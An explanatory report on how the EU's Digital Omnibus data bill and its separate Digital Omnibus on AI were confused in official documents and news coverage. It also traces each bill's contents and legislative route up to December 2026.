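# The confusion between the EU's Digital Omnibus and its Digital Omnibus on AI

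## What the two proposals contain

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the body that drafts European Union laws, published two bills to simplify the EU's digital rules. The "Digital Omnibus", which this report calls the Data Omnibus, would change the law on personal data, cookies, data sharing and the reporting of security incidents. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", here called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Omnibus has been law since 27 July 2026, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. In early December 2026 the Data Omnibus was still under negotiation and had no legal force.

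An omnibus is a single bill that amends several existing laws at once. The Data Omnibus would amend nine laws and repeal four. The AI Omnibus mostly amends the AI Act, with smaller changes to the EU's rules on civil aviation and, in the adopted version, machinery. An early summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), described the AI bill as "quick fixes" and the data bill as the more complex of the two. In the EU's records, the Data Omnibus is COM(2025) 837, procedure 2025/0360(COD), and the AI Omnibus is COM(2025) 836, procedure 2025/0359(COD).

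### How an EU bill becomes law

Both bills follow the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and the directly elected European Parliament then decides on it "on an equal footing" with the Council, made up of the member states' governments, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025). In Parliament, one or more committees take charge of the bill, and a member called the rapporteur drafts the committee's position and leads its negotiation. Parliament and the Council each adopt a negotiating mandate, the position from which they will bargain. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission then meet in a trilogue to settle a common text.

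After a deal in trilogue, Parliament and the Council must still vote on the agreed text before it can become law, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted when the AI Omnibus was at that stage. Once approved and signed, the text is published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the AI Omnibus appeared there on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, which ended its legislative process. Because it is a regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without the national laws that a directive requires.

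Several versions of a bill circulate under one title: the proposal, the two mandates, the trilogue deal and the final act. The AI Omnibus changed considerably between the proposal and the final act.

### The Data Omnibus as proposed

The largest changes in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as information about an identified or identifiable person. The Commission proposed to make this definition depend on who holds the information. Data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them.

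If a hospital replaced its patients' names with codes, kept the key and passed the coded records to a software firm, the records would still be personal data for the hospital. They would not be personal data for the firm if it had no realistic way of working out who the patients were, so the GDPR would not apply to the firm's handling of them. The Commission would also gain the power to set criteria for when coded data stops being personal for a given holder.

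Other amendments to the GDPR are narrower. An organisation would have to report a data breach to the authorities only when it was likely to create a high risk for people, and would have 96 hours to do so. It could refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. It could also base a decision solely on automated processing where this was necessary for a contract, even if a human could have taken the decision.

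Cookie rules would largely move into the GDPR. At present the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications and access to users' devices, requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a phone or computer, with limited exceptions. The GDPR governs what happens to any personal data afterwards, and different national authorities may supervise the two stages. Under a new GDPR Article 88a, one law would cover both stages whenever personal data from an individual's device is involved. Consent would remain the rule, with exceptions for:

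- transmitting a communication
- providing a service that the user has asked for
- measuring a site's audience in aggregate, for the site's own use
- keeping the service or the device secure

Users could refuse with a single click, and a site could not ask again for at least six months after a refusal. (The summary in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* applies the six months to consent, but the proposed article applies them to refusal.) Later, sites would have to obey choices sent automatically by users' browsers. Media services would be exempt because the Commission wanted to protect the advertising income that pays for journalism.

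The proposal would also merge three laws on data sharing into the Data Act, which already gives users of connected devices rights over the data those devices produce. The three are the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data. Most of their content would survive, including the ban on national rules that force companies to keep data in one country. But public bodies could charge very large companies more for reusing public data, and holders of trade secrets would have stronger grounds for refusing to share them. Governments could demand data from businesses only in public emergencies.

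The Commission proposed a single online entry point for reporting security incidents. A bank hit by a cyberattack may currently have to report the same event under financial, cybersecurity and data protection law. Under the proposal, it would file once, and the system would pass the report to each competent authority. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would build and run the system, normally without access to the reports. Apart from the new threshold and deadline for data breaches, reporting duties would stay much as they are.

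Finally, the bill would repeal the 2019 platform-to-business regulation, which protects traders who sell through online platforms. The Commission argued that two newer platform laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, have largely superseded it. A few of its provisions would stay in force until the end of 2032 because other laws refer to them.

### The AI Omnibus as proposed and as adopted

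Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules are those for high-risk AI systems, which cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, in fields that include employment, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products.

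By late 2025, the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were behind schedule, and some member states had not yet named their supervisory authorities. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would therefore have tied the starting date to the availability of standards or other support tools. According to Niestadt's briefing for members of Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, and to products twelve months after. If no confirmation came, they would apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028.

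Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and kept the dates. Under the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready. Late standards could not have postponed the rules beyond those dates under the Commission's version either, but that version allowed an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed the tools in January 2027, for instance, the rules for hiring software would have applied that July.

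Interest groups had disagreed on this point. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards and guidance, so that its members would not face rules they had no practical way to follow. Niestadt recorded that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for the two fixed dates that eventually became law. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they leave companies at risk if the standards arrive late. The final act addresses this risk only with a statement in its preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time.

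The original AI Act made companies responsible for AI literacy. It required providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and having the Commission and the member states encourage training instead. It estimated that this change would have saved businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum saving of €429.5 million that Niestadt reported for the whole bill.

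The adopted Article 4 keeps a duty on companies but softens it. Providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and the member states must help them, partly by publishing practical examples. A summary of the November 2025 proposal that says companies no longer have a literacy duty is therefore wrong about the present law. The savings estimate also needs caution because it assumed a change that the legislators did not fully adopt.

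The AI Office, a part of the Commission, gained a larger role in both versions. The proposal put it in charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same provider made both. It would also supervise AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission intended to define most of the Office's enforcement powers later in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission itself adopts under the main law.

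Parliament and the Council wrote those powers into the law. The Office can demand information, inspect business premises, order access to an AI system and impose fines. It can accept binding promises from a company instead of issuing a finding against that company. Companies have rights of defence and can go to the EU's Court of Justice. The legislators also extended the Office's authority to cases where two companies in the same group made the model and the system, but excluded several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, where national authorities remain responsible.

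During the negotiations, the legislators added two bans that were not in the Commission's list of changes. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

The bans cover only some of the image generators capable of such output. A provider breaks the law if it markets a system for that purpose. It also breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable safeguards against such output, and the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental results do not count.

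Two smaller provisions also changed between proposal and law. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems used in a high-risk field that they judge not to be high-risk. The final act keeps the registration requirement but requires less information. The Commission also proposed giving providers of generative AI on the market before 2 August 2026 six extra months to mark its output as artificial, but the final act gives them four.

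### Where the two bills meet

Both proposals cover data and AI, although their titles suggest that one covers data and the other AI. The Data Omnibus contains rules written specifically for AI developers, and the AI Omnibus contains a rule on sensitive personal data. The subjects overlap because training an AI system usually means processing data, often about people.

The proposed GDPR Article 88c is the best-known AI provision in the Data Omnibus. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". The latter allows an organisation to use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. Under Article 88c as the Commission drafted it, developing and operating AI could qualify as such an interest. The balancing test would still apply, with particular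 weight for children, and consent would still be necessary where another law explicitly requires it. Developers would have to limit the data they select, tell people more about its use and give them an unconditional right to object. They would also have to guard against a model disclosing personal data it has retained, although the draft says "non-disclosure", evidently by mistake. The clause could still change in the negotiations.

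Article 4a of the AI Act comes from the AI Omnibus and is already law. It concerns what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. A developer may need this data to find out whether a system treats one group worse than another. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed to extend it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, where the processing was necessary to detect and correct bias. Parliament and the Council accepted the wider scope but restored the stricter requirement that the processing be "strictly necessary". An organisation may use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record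 its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

The boundary between the bills is also harder to see because the Data Omnibus has its own exception for sensitive data in AI, in proposed additions to Article 9 of the GDPR. The exception covers sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to remove any such data they find or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's output. The clause does not mention bias, but the European Parliament's official summary of the Data Omnibus lists bias detection, the subject of Article 4a in the other bill, among its purposes. *The Digital Omnibus*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, also presents the GDPR clauses and Article 4a as parts of one reform.

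Take a company that trains a model to rank job applicants, using the CVs of people who applied in the past. Its legal questions fall under both bills:

| The company's question | Relevant law | Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it train on the CVs without consent? | GDPR Article 6 and proposed Article 88c | Data Omnibus | Existing GDPR applies |
| What must it do if some CVs reveal an illness or a religion? | GDPR Article 9 and its proposed additions | Data Omnibus | Existing GDPR applies |
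| Can it use data on ethnic origin to test the model for bias? | AI Act Article 4a | AI Omnibus | Yes, under strict conditions |
| When do the high-risk rules start for hiring models? | AI Act Article 113 | AI Omnibus | 2 December 2027 |
| Can it reject applicants by software alone? | GDPR Article 22 and its proposed rewording | Data Omnibus | Existing GDPR applies |

If the company puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

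For the CVs, the company can already argue that it has a legitimate interest under the GDPR's general wording, but it cannot yet cite Article 88c in support. For the bias test, it can rely on Article 4a today. Article 4a covers only the test and the correction, so the company may not keep the data on ethnic origin as ordinary training material.

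## How names and news coverage merged the two

The two bills overlap in both subject and name. Much of the loose wording in later coverage resembles the Commission's own. The Commission referred to a single Digital Omnibus before it had published any bill, and it still did so on the day it published both.

### One name in the official documents

From 16 September to 14 October 2025, the Commission held a call for evidence, inviting outsiders to send in research and experience before it finished drafting the legislation. Its announcement, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), concerned "the upcoming Digital Omnibus". According to the European Parliament's page on the Data Omnibus, the call covered the application of the AI Act as well as data law, cookies, incident reporting and electronic identity, so one call preceded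 both bills.

The Brussels news service Agence Europe, in *European Commission launches work on its future 'omnibus' legislation*, expected one "'omnibus' simplification proposal" that might reopen both the AI Act and the GDPR. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights organisations, responded to the call by criticising "the Digital Omnibus" and the wider digital package. The Commission had not yet published the two bills, so neither organisation was confusing them.

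On 19 November the Commission kept the name "Digital Omnibus" for the package and also gave it to one of the two bills, the Data Omnibus. The web page *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) presents only that bill. But the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied both bills uses the name for the whole package, placing the AI Act amendments in "a separate legal proposal part of the Digital Omnibus".

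The European Commission's press release made it hard to see that there were two proposals. *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (2025) announced "a digital omnibus" that streamlines rules on AI, cybersecurity and data. It described the AI Act changes first but never used the title "Digital Omnibus on AI". It mentioned "digital omnibus legislative proposals", in the plural, only near the end, under "Next Steps".

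The questions-and-answers page, *Digital Package*, also refers to "a digital omnibus", but it groups the Commission's answers under three headings: "Digital Omnibus - Data rules", "Digital Omnibus - Cybersecurity rules" and "Digital Omnibus - AI Act". The headings follow subject matter, so a reader could as easily count one bill or three, although the data and cybersecurity rules belong to one bill and the AI Act changes to another. A news article of the same day, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), also uses the singular "new digital omnibus". Its further reading list includes the "Digital omnibus on AI (Regulation)" but not the Data Omnibus.

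The Council's name for the package, "Omnibus VII", adds to the confusion because the numeral counts the Commission's simplification packages, and the seventh contains two omnibus bills. In its press release, the Commission called the digital package "the seventh omnibus proposal", as if it were a single proposal. When the Commission presented the package to national officials on 21 November, the Council's cover sheet gave only the Data Omnibus's procedure number, although the slides covered the AI Act first. The cover sheet for the Commission's next session with them, on 1 December, gave both numbers.

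Document numbers can also cause confusion. Three of the four main chapters in the staff working document, SWD(2025) 836, concern the Data Omnibus. But the document shares its number with the AI Omnibus, COM(2025) 836, so readers may assume it accompanies that proposal alone.

| Name or number | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus | The package, or the Data Omnibus alone |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | The AI Omnibus |
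| Omnibus VII | Both bills |
| Digital package | In the Commission's usage, both bills plus a data strategy and a proposal for business wallets |
| COM(2025) 836 | The AI Omnibus as proposed |
| COM(2025) 837 | The Data Omnibus as proposed |
| SWD(2025) 836 | The staff working document on both bills |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | The AI Omnibus as adopted |

### Accurate shorthand for the package

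The Commission itself calls the package the Digital Omnibus, so writers can correctly use that name if they make clear that the package contains more than one bill. SCL, a British association for technology law, did this in *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), which describes the omnibus's "core proposals". The law firm Arendt used the same name in a headline, *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, and listed "two regulation proposals" underneath.

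News reporters could distinguish the two proposals on deadline. Europe.Table's *Omnibus package on AI and data* (2025), published the day after the announcement, refers to "two omnibus proposals" in its opening sentence. Agence Europe's report on a related consultation, *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital legislative arsenal*, also correctly refers to the "'Omnibus' legislative package".

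Six months later, Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment made the distinction between the package and the bill clear in a short press release. It identified the bill that had a deal in the headline, *Provisional agreement reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, and explained in the notes that the Digital Omnibus "includes two legislative proposals".

### Two bills described as one law

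Other writers described the package as a single bill. *EU Plan To Simplify GDPR Targets AI Training And Cookie Consent*, published in November 2025 by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for online marketers, mentions a package at first. But its summary refers to a "Digital Omnibus proposal" that "would relax parts of GDPR and the AI Act", and the article treats the delay for high-risk AI and the new cookie rules as parts of the same proposal. *EU Calls for 'Cutting Red Tape' for Tech Companies*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, repeats almost word for word the Commission's reference to a single "digital omnibus".

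Some writers knew both names but still treated the two proposals as one bill. *EU simplification agenda* (2025), published on the British public-sector news site wired-gov, had separate entries for an "AI Omnibus" and a "Data Omnibus" but presented them as two areas of one proposal. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Digital Package consolidating GDPR, ePrivacy and AI Act rules* gave both official titles correctly but then described "a draft 'Digital Package' bill" covering all the subjects, although no such bill exists.

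A February 2026 report by Monika Ermert for the German technology site heise, *Digital "Omnibus"*, is harder to classify. It covers a parliamentary committee's first discussion of the package, and Ermert correctly used the plural "legislative proposals" in the opening sentence. Further down, Ermert used the singular, "a digital omnibus law", but the contents listed for it, a merger of data laws and a single contact point for reporting data losses, do belong to the Data Omnibus. Ermert then moved from the definition of personal data to the classification of high-risk AI without explaining that these belong to different bills. The report also dates the proposals to December 2025, a month late.

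The error had limited practical effect in these early months because both bills were still only proposals. Search Engine Journal told readers that "nothing has changed in law yet" and that they did not need to alter their cookie banners or AI workflows because of the omnibus. That advice was sound for both bills, but it could not prepare readers for only one of them becoming law.

### One bill's status given to the other

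In November 2025, both the Data Omnibus and the AI Omnibus were proposals, so "the Digital Omnibus is a proposal" was true of either. After 27 July 2026, only the AI Omnibus was in force, and shortening its official title to "the Digital Omnibus" gave the false impression that the Data Omnibus was in force.

On 2 June 2026, two parliamentary committees approved the deal on the AI Omnibus by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reported this as a vote on "the so-called 'digital omnibus' legislative package". It describes the package as simplifying rules on AI, and all its facts about the vote fit the AI bill. But the previous November, Agence Europe had used nearly the same phrase for both bills, so a subscriber who remembered that could reasonably have concluded that the GDPR changes had a deal as well.

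Stan's article for the technology news site The Next Web, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026), appeared on 10 July, two days after the signing of the AI Omnibus. Its standfirst describes the EU's deregulation drive as "weakening the GDPR and delaying the AI Act". This is a mild case of the confusion, since those words can describe an effort still under way. But they present the two changes as equally advanced, when the delay to the AI Act had final approval and the GDPR changes in the Data Omnibus did not. The headline on the page, in which Europe has "torched its own rulebook", strengthens the impression that both changes were final.

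Two later pieces have imprecise headlines but accurate text. The law firm CMS published one of them, *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026), on 29 July, and its full headline includes the words "streamlined AI Act compliance rules are now in force". The body uses the correct title, "Digital Omnibus on AI", and places the new law within the broader Omnibus VII package. CMS had used the correct title in the headline of an earlier article, when the bill was only a proposal and the difference mattered less.

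On 1 September the academic site Verfassungsblog published Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The subtitle describes "The Digital Omnibus" as a missed opportunity to fix the AI Act, while the first paragraph calls the law the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Anyone who opens either piece can tell which law it concerns, but someone who sees only the headline in a search result or a newsletter cannot be as sure. A website owner who had read in Search Engine Journal that the Digital Omnibus would relax the cookie rules might see the start of the CMS headline and think the rules had already been relaxed.

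The shorthand also appears in the body of *EU AI Act implementation*, which the public policy scholar Philip Haynes wrote for the ALFIE research project in November 2026. Haynes called the law "the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744)" and described its effects on the AI Act. The regulation number is correct, but "Digital Omnibus" is the official title of the other bill, which was still under negotiation that month.

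None of these passages states outright that the cookie or GDPR changes have become law. Readers reach that false conclusion by combining a true report about the AI Omnibus with an earlier true report about the Data Omnibus. The error is hard to correct because an editor checking either article alone might find nothing wrong except a title.

### One bill's contents given to the other

A different error puts provisions in the wrong bill. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association for makers of outdoor equipment, told its members in *Commission publishes Digital package on simplification* about a "Digital Omnibus proposal on AI" that would streamline rules on "AI, cybersecurity, and data". The Commission's press release used the same list to describe the whole package. The list is wrong for the AI bill, COM(2025) 836, which does not contain the new incident-reporting system.

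The heise report contains a related slip. According to its standfirst, the Commission's plans "aim to combine various data laws and AI regulations", but neither bill would merge the data laws with the AI Act.

Sources differ even on the number of bills. The Italian research institute I-Com (2026) counted "three coordinated proposals (COM(2025) 835–837)" in the Digital Omnibus, but only 836 and 837 are omnibus bills.

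The Commission's estimate of savings can lead to a similar mistake. In its press release, the Commission promises up to €5 billion in lower administrative costs by 2029, and on its questions-and-answers page it attributes this sum to the "data, AI and cyber legislation" together. Writers who use "Digital Omnibus" for only one of the bills and quote the €5 billion figure are crediting that bill with the other's savings too.

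### Writers who kept the bills apart

Clear accounts were available from the first week. Clifford Chance's *All aboard the Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm briefing of 25 November, describes the package as "two proposed omnibus laws", sets out what each bill contains, and notes that both include rules on AI and privacy. The *Digital Omnibus Package Series* on Inside Privacy, a legal blog, also separates the two regulations before turning to the AI bill. The *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker* (2026) from MediaLaws, a site on media and technology law, lists the official steps for each bill separately, under its COM number.

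In its guide *Digital Omnibus package*, the law firm Osborne Clarke headed a section "Two proposals, one package: Digital Omnibus vs Digital Omnibus on AI" and defined the first name as the data bill. It later wrote that "the Digital Omnibus" would change a cut-off date in the AI Act, which is the wrong bill by its own definition. The slip does little harm because the surrounding section is about the AI Omnibus, but it shows how hard the official names are to use consistently, even for someone who has just explained them.

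Several writers avoided the problem by inventing a name for the data bill. Clifford Chance called it the "Digital Legislation Omnibus". *A Digital Omnibus* (2026), which Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė wrote for a parliamentary committee, used "General Proposal", and the Irish government used "Digital Omnibus on the digital acquis" ("acquis" is EU jargon for existing law). Each label is clear within its own document, but a search for one will miss texts that use another. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, kept "Digital Omnibus" for the data bill in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* and used "AI Omnibus" for the AI bill. It could then explain that one was in the final stage of negotiations while Parliament could still ask for more analysis of the other. Only the COM and procedure numbers refer to the same bill in every document.

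### Is it the most common error?

The strongest claim about the confusion comes from Köksal, a law firm that advises Turkish companies on EU rules. Its *EU Digital Omnibus Package (COM(2025) 836 and COM(2025) 837)* (2026), which describes the position in July 2026, calls conflating the two bills "the most common error in circulating commentary". It gives no figures and cites no study, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's impression. The examples above cannot confirm it, since they illustrate types of wording and are not a representative sample. Testing the claim would require collecting articles without regard to how they use the name, counting how many misstate the number of bills, their status or their contents, and comparing that count with the counts for other mistakes.

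One of those other mistakes appears on Köksal's own page. Köksal separates the two bills carefully and warns companies not to delay work on cookie consent because of a bill that has not passed. But the page's account of the signed AI Omnibus includes two changes that Parliament and the Council had not accepted: tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, and ending companies' own duty on AI literacy.

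## Separate routes through Parliament and Council

The AI Omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission published it. The Council took eleven months to agree a negotiating mandate for the Data Omnibus, which was published on the same day, and Parliament still had not agreed one in early December 2026. The two bills had different rapporteurs, and only the AI Omnibus had a deadline.

### Two procedures from the first day

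The two bills were separate proposals from the start, although the gap between the dates can suggest that legislators split the AI part from a single bill so that it could move faster. When the Council received the European Commission's staff working document on 20 November 2025, the day after publication, the cover sheet already listed a procedure number for each bill. The Commission did not present the package to national officials until 21 November. Parliament and the Council could therefore move the AI Omnibus ahead without first splitting a bill.

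### The deadline of 2 August 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, the next major stage was the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit, due on 2 August 2026.

The AI Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months, but it had to be in force before 2 August to stop them from applying first. If it had taken effect in October, companies would have been under the full high-risk rules for two months and then free of them until December 2027. Until the law passed, a company selling hiring software could not be sure whether to pay for compliance work that summer. After the deal in May, Parliament said in a statement, included in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, that both institutions aimed to adopt the law before 2 August.

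Some rules still applied from 2 August despite the postponement. New chatbots, for example, had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.

The Data Omnibus has no comparable date. If it is late, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive go on applying as they do now.

### The AI Omnibus from mandate to trilogue

In Parliament, two committees shared responsibility for the AI Omnibus: IMCO, which deals with consumer protection and the internal market, and LIBE, which deals with civil liberties, justice and home affairs. IMCO's rapporteur was Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and LIBE's was Michael McNamara of the liberal group Renew Europe. The culture and legal affairs committees gave the lead committees non-binding opinions.

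The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026, according to MediaLaws. On 18 March, Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees approved its draft position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament adopted it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's official record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Trilogues began the same day, and the Jacques Delors Centre noted that negotiators planned to hold the last one on 28 April.

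By then Parliament and the Council agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules but disagreed about AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I of the AI Act lists those laws in two sections. Products under Section A, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the high-risk rules directly as well as their own safety law. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly to products under Section B, whose own laws govern the AI too. Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B, and the Council refused.

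Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports arguments on both sides. The German manufacturer Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had recently backed lighter rules for industrial AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP negotiating for Parliament, objected that moving every product law would split one common framework into "twelve separate compliance logics".

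### The failed trilogue of April

The talks on 28 April broke down after 12 hours, at about two the next morning. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that they would resume in May. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* called the subject of the talks "the so-called Digital Omnibus", although the Data Omnibus had not reached a trilogue.

The Greens blamed the EPP for stalling the talks. According to Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Kokalari delayed for hours, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president at the talks, then proposed a two-week break. The Greens said the EPP had relied on far-right votes and acted on orders from Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Kim van Sparrentak, the group's negotiator in IMCO, called it "a German EPP coup". Markéta Gregorová, its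 negotiator in LIBE, said the Greens had come to the talks to close a deal on banning "nudifier" apps and that the EPP had put exemptions for industry first.

In comments quoted by Bracy, Kokalari placed the responsibility on the Council. Kokalari said that Parliament had voted for "a strong mandate" to simplify the AI Act, and that the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. Kokalari added that more time would allow a deal before the high-risk rules took effect.

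The two accounts agree that the obstacle was the treatment of products. Luca Bertuzzi, a correspondent for the regulatory news service MLex, also described the demand as Parliament's, which supports Kokalari's claim to have been defending the mandate. His description does not settle whether the EPP should have risked the August deadline over the demand. Merz had publicly supported the demand, but the Greens offered no evidence that he or von der Leyen had given orders.

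Outside the talks, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association Digital Europe, welcomed the delay as another chance to avoid up to €31 billion in compliance costs. Laura Caroli, who had advised Benifei on the original AI Act, feared that the delay could sink the bill.

### From the May deal to the Official Journal

Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, eight days after the breakdown. The deal moved the machinery law to Section B, a much smaller change than the complete shift Benifei had opposed. Member states' ambassadors approved the text on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026).

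IMCO and LIBE followed on 2 June, by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. On 16 June the full Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The plenary figures are the same in Parliament's legislative record and its press release, *AI Act* (2026). The counts for the March and June committee votes come only from Agence Europe.

Support fell from 89% of those voting in March to 65% in June, mostly because of abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which draws on Parliament's voting data, breaks the June result down by group. The three groups to the right of the EPP accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. French members cast 57 of the abstentions, about a third. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. The Greens, who had accused the EPP of a coup seven weeks earlier, mostly voted in favour,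 by 35 to 2 with 9 abstentions.

The Council adopted the AI Omnibus on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) places the vote at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs, so a search of digital ministers' meetings would miss it. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

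### The Data Omnibus in Parliament

LIBE also shares responsibility for the Data Omnibus, but with the committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE). The Jacques Delors Centre noted that in spring 2026, when trilogues on the AI Omnibus were already under way, members were reportedly still arguing over who would be responsible for which parts of the Data Omnibus and how they would work together.

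ITRE's rapporteur is Aura Salla of the EPP, and LIBE's is Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group. Salla's appointment was announced on 11 February. In a letter published two weeks later in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), seven campaign groups, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked ITRE's coordinators to withdraw the appointment.

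Salla was Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023. The groups wrote that the job had included lobbying Parliament on privacy rules and running Meta's EU lobbying team. They also wrote that Meta had received seven GDPR fines in five years, totalling €2.6 billion, and would gain from a weaker law. They believed Parliament's code of conduct required Salla to declare the Meta job as a potential conflict of interest, and alleged that Salla had not done so. They cited no ruling on that point and published the letter without a reply from Salla.

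Salla kept the role. In early October the two rapporteurs were working through more than 1,500 amendments other members had proposed to their draft report, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. They also disagreed about the purpose of the bill. Kaljurand said at an event held by the consumer organisation BEUC that there could be no compromise on data protection, and doubted that eroding it would make Europe more competitive. Salla said at a *Financial Times* event that Europe needed real deregulation and would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data. Salla also accused the Socialists and Democrats, among others, of not wanting to change the GDPR at all.

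IMCO only advises on the Digital Omnibus. MediaLaws lists IMCO's opinion under 5 November 2026 and a committee vote on the draft opinion under 10 November. Parliament's mandate has to come through ITRE and LIBE, so the IMCO vote did not provide one.

### The Data Omnibus in the Council

The Council had hoped to settle its own position by the end of June. Tar (2026) reported on 25 June, in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*, that the bill had come off the agenda for the next day's meeting of ambassadors. Ireland inherited the bill in July, when it took over the Council's rotating presidency from Cyprus.

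*Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech trade association AAVIT, lists the states that had asked for more time as Germany, the Czech Republic, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria. AAVIT and more than 30 other associations had campaigned against a rushed agreement on a text they considered too timid, so it was not a neutral observer. But its list is consistent with Ströbele Romero's later report, which describes Germany as the strongest advocate of further changes and names Poland, the Czech Republic, Sweden and Denmark as others pressing for them.

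The eight states could together stop the bill because they have about half of the EU's population. A Council position on this kind of law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

Tar's headline that governments could not agree on the Digital Omnibus appeared on a Thursday, and the Council adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI" the following Monday. A reader could easily take the two names for one bill and think it had become law days after governments failed to agree on it.

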